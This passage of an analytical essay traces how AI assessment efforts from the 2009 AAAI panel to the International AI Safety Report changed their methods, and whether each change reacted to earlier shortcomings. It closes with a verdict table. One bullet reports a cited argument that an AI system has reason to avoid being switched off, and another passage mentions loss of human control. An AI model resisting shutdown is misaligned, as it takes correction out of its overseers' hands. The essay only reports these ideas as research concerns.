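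The Future of Life Institute may well have known about the 2009 panel's report, since its staff read existing reports while drafting the 2017 principles. But in its account of the process, the institute does not name or criticize those reports, so the claim that it was reacting to the 2009 panel's lack of a vote is unsupported.

There is slightly better evidence that the principles were a reaction to more recent documents. In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute, one signatory described them as "something like a meta-analysis" of proposals from the previous year or so, mentioning Stanford, the White House and the engineering association IEEE. The signatory thought someone needed to consolidate these lists. This makes a reaction plausible, but it is one supporter's interpretation and doesn't explain why the organisers chose a 90% threshold.

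### The corrections in the second Stanford report

The organisers of the One Hundred Year Study (AI100) admitted several defects before they tried to fix them. Grosz and Stone wrote in December 2018 that the first panel had been too narrow and that the committee was designing a more inclusive process. Preparatory workshops followed in 2019, and the next panel started work in autumn 2020. In the 2021 report, AI100 attributes the workshops to feedback on the first report, but makes no such statement about the 2009 panel.

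The organisers published their reason for the change almost three years before the new report came out, so they did not invent it afterwards. This makes the change the best-documented reaction in this history.

The wider scope was also a reaction to an earlier blind spot. Grosz and Stone explained that the 2016 panel covered only North American cities because it did not have time to consider how much cities and cultures vary around the world. They expected later studies to be more international, and the 2021 study was. They also expected later panels to cover military uses, but the 2021 panel did so only in a case study within one section.

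The organisers' documented reaction solved one of the two problems much better than the other. The second panel had much broader expertise, but its members still came mostly from American institutions.

Two more changes were plausibly reactions to earlier blind spots. The 2016 panel's question covered one continent and one date, so later panels could not reuse it. The standing questions fixed that weakness, but the committee did not call the earlier design a mistake. The annual AI Index, first published in December 2017, eased the problem of the five-year gap between main studies, but Grosz and Stone call it a complement to those studies and do not say that five years had proved too long.

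The changes in 2021 had another possible cause, since AI systems were already influencing loans, criminal sentences and medical care. AI100 notes that the 2021 panelists compared their report with the first one and found that the use of words such as "bias", "privacy" and "safety" showed a shift in views on social and ethical concerns. A panel appointed in 2020 might have included more social scientists even if nobody had complained about the first one. Feedback may therefore not have been the only cause, though this doesn't weaken the claim that it contributed.

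### Whether the International AI Safety Report looked back

Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* knew the earlier efforts well. Bengio had signed the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Life Institute published his comment that a more equal society would reduce the danger of people misusing AI. Of those who worked on the January 2025 edition, Dietterich, Russell and Hiroaki Kitano had each worked on an earlier effort, and Percy Liang had served on the Stanford study's Standing Committee. Vincent Conitzer, who chaired that committee as recently as April 2024, became a senior adviser for the 2026 edition.

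The opening pages of the interim and January 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report trace its origins to Bletchley Park and do not mention the AAAI panel, the Asilomar principles or the One Hundred Year Study. The interim edition says that experts nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations had come together "for the first time in history". Bengio called the January 2025 edition "an unprecedented effort". Both descriptions are fair if they refer to the international nominations, but they could easily give readers the impression that no scientists had attempted a broad assessment of AI before.

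The UK government likewise credited the IPCC when it announced the guiding principles, but it did not mention any earlier assessment of AI. When Bengio and his colleagues explained why they narrowed the 2026 edition, they did not mention a failure of earlier panels either.

The International AI Safety Report's long reference lists could include one of the earlier documents, perhaps the 2021 Stanford report as a source on jobs or bias. Such a citation would only show that the writers knew the document, which is already clear from the names of the contributors. To meet the second condition, they would have to criticise how an earlier group had worked. The most natural places for such criticism are the explanations of the report's origins and principles, which contain none.

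Informal learning is quite possible. Dietterich could have told the writers what he thought the 2009 panel had done badly, and Kitano or Liang could have done the same for the Stanford reports. Such advice might have left no record, and without one there is no way to distinguish its influence from that of a climate body that the government openly named.

The leaders of the One Hundred Year Study changed their position without criticising their old one. Their statement, *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), made ten recommendations in April 2024, a month before the interim report. The last is to prioritise the study of potential catastrophes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". The leaders wanted researchers to simulate such threats in advance, and they wanted laws to prevent the release of powerful systems that do not meet standards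 of due diligence.

In 2009 Horvitz co-wrote a report that passed on advice to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2024 he and his co-authors pointed to new capabilities emerging from neural networks, not to a mistake by the earlier panel. Their six references include both Stanford reports and his 2014 plan, but not the 2009 report. Horvitz may simply have changed his mind after new evidence, which is reasonable, but a better-designed panel might still have taken radical outcomes more seriously in 2009.

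### Four nearer causes

The participants themselves most often cite faster progress as the cause. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to produce striking results in image recognition around 2012, and Selman's slides show how such results affected researchers. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, politicians and the public could see the progress too.

Rapid progress in AI explains the demand for new assessments better than it explains their methods, and it cannot alone explain why Bengio's team wrote an evidence synthesis. The work of AAAI's second presidential panel overlapped with the writing of the January 2025 edition. Both groups had the same technology to assess and much the same research to draw on, but AAAI used an invited panel and a survey.

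Government demand explains much more of the change. Officials wanted a summary of the research that many countries could use at their summits, and by February 2024 the UK government had planned two versions of the report, each timed for a summit. This demand explains the government nominees and the original timetable. It probably also explains why the report made no policy recommendations, since 30 governments would have found it hard to support a report that did.

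The International AI Safety Report took much of its design from the IPCC, but not the IPCC's formal confidence grades. Even if Horvitz and Selman had published a hundred pages with full references and a count of every opinion, the UK government would still have wanted a report after the Bletchley Park summit, and would almost certainly still have looked to the IPCC as a model.

The growth of research is a weaker explanation for the use of references. It helps explain why the later reports cite so much, since there were no experiments on large language models to cite in 2009. But it cannot explain why the 2009 report cites nothing. Several of the sources that Russell and colleagues used were already available:

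- I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vernor Vinge had written about the singularity in 1993.
- Dan Weld and Oren Etzioni had argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them credibly safe. Etzioni was on the 2009 panel.
- Steve Omohundro had given a talk in 2007 on self-improving AI, which Russell and colleagues cite for the argument that a system has reason to avoid being switched off.

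Horvitz and Selman wanted a crisp report and had written only an interim one. This probably explains the missing references better than a shortage of literature does.

### Corrections within the series

The case that changes were reactions is much stronger within the International AI Safety Report's own series, where all three conditions are met. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio wrote that there were "no doubt perspectives and evidence" that this "first attempt" had failed to capture. He called feedback precious and promised to use it. Eight months later, in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, he listed the changes since the interim edition, such as new topics and more clearly identified evidence gaps.

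The corrections to the second edition's content were reactions to earlier blind spots, but the edition itself was not, because the government had planned it before the first came out.

Outside review also expanded. The interim edition thanks five British organisations for comments and support, including the government's own AI Safety Institute. The January 2025 edition names 33 reviewing organisations from civil society and industry, many of them outside Britain. Bengio wrote that their feedback had made the report more comprehensive. This fits his earlier admission about missing perspectives, but he didn't say that the interim edition had too few reviewers. The smaller number could also reflect a tighter schedule, since the team produced the interim edition in about six months in 2024. It is therefore plausible that the wider review was a reaction to an earlier blind spot.

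The International AI Safety Report did not change in response to every criticism. Ireland's nominee had asked in print for future editions to cover education and human rights assessments, but neither subject got its own section in the January 2025 edition. The writers may have discussed them elsewhere, or may have decided that other topics mattered more. Printing an objection makes it easier for readers to check whether anyone responded.

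The Key Updates of 2025 also count as a reaction to an earlier blind spot, because Bengio justified them by saying that the series' yearly schedule was too slow. Rapid change in AI also explains them, but the two explanations are compatible, since a yearly report is too slow only if its subject changes quickly.

### A verdict on each change

Some of the rival causes below probably contributed even where the reaction is documented.

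| Change of method | Evidence for a reaction | Rival cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recurring study instead of one panel (2014) | Horvitz wrote that a single setting was not enough for many topics | Advances in AI since 2009 | Documented |
| A public archive of deliberations (2014 plan) | Fits the thin record of the 2009 panel, but Horvitz did not give this reason | A long study needs records | Plausible |
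| A research agenda with a long-term half (2015) | Russell and colleagues knew the panel but called their work a continuation | Advances in machine perception and deep learning | Unsupported |
| One consolidated list of principles (2017) | A signatory described a need to combine recent proposals | Continuation of the Puerto Rico conference | Plausible |
| A 90% threshold (2017) | The organisers named no defect in earlier reports | Search for a shared vision | Unsupported |
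| An annual AI Index (2017) | Fits the five-year gap, but Grosz and Stone call it a complement | Growing demand for data on AI | Plausible |
| Broader expertise (2021) | The organisers admitted the defect in 2018 and cited feedback in 2021 | Growing concern about bias and other social effects | Documented |
| Worldwide scope (2021) | Grosz and Stone blamed the narrow scope on lack of time and expected a wider one | Spread of AI around the world | Documented |
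| Standing questions (2021) | Fits the first report's one-off question, which nobody called a mistake | First opportunity to compare two reports | Plausible |
| Government nominees on an advisory panel (2024) | None in the stated origins | Bletchley Park and the IPCC | Unsupported |
| An evidence synthesis with rules on sources (2024) | Fits the lack of references in 2009, but the stated model was the IPCC | Government demand, the IPCC and a larger literature | Unsupported |
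| New topics and clearer evidence gaps (January 2025) | Bengio admitted that the interim edition had gaps | New research and more time | Documented, within the series |
| Wider outside review (January 2025) | Fits Bengio's admission about missing perspectives | More time | Plausible, within the series |
| Key Updates between editions (2025) | Bengio argued that yearly publication was too slow | Rapid progress in AI | Documented, within the series |
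| Narrower scope (2026) | The stated reasons do not include a failure of earlier panels | The Bletchley Declaration and the United Nations panel | Unsupported |
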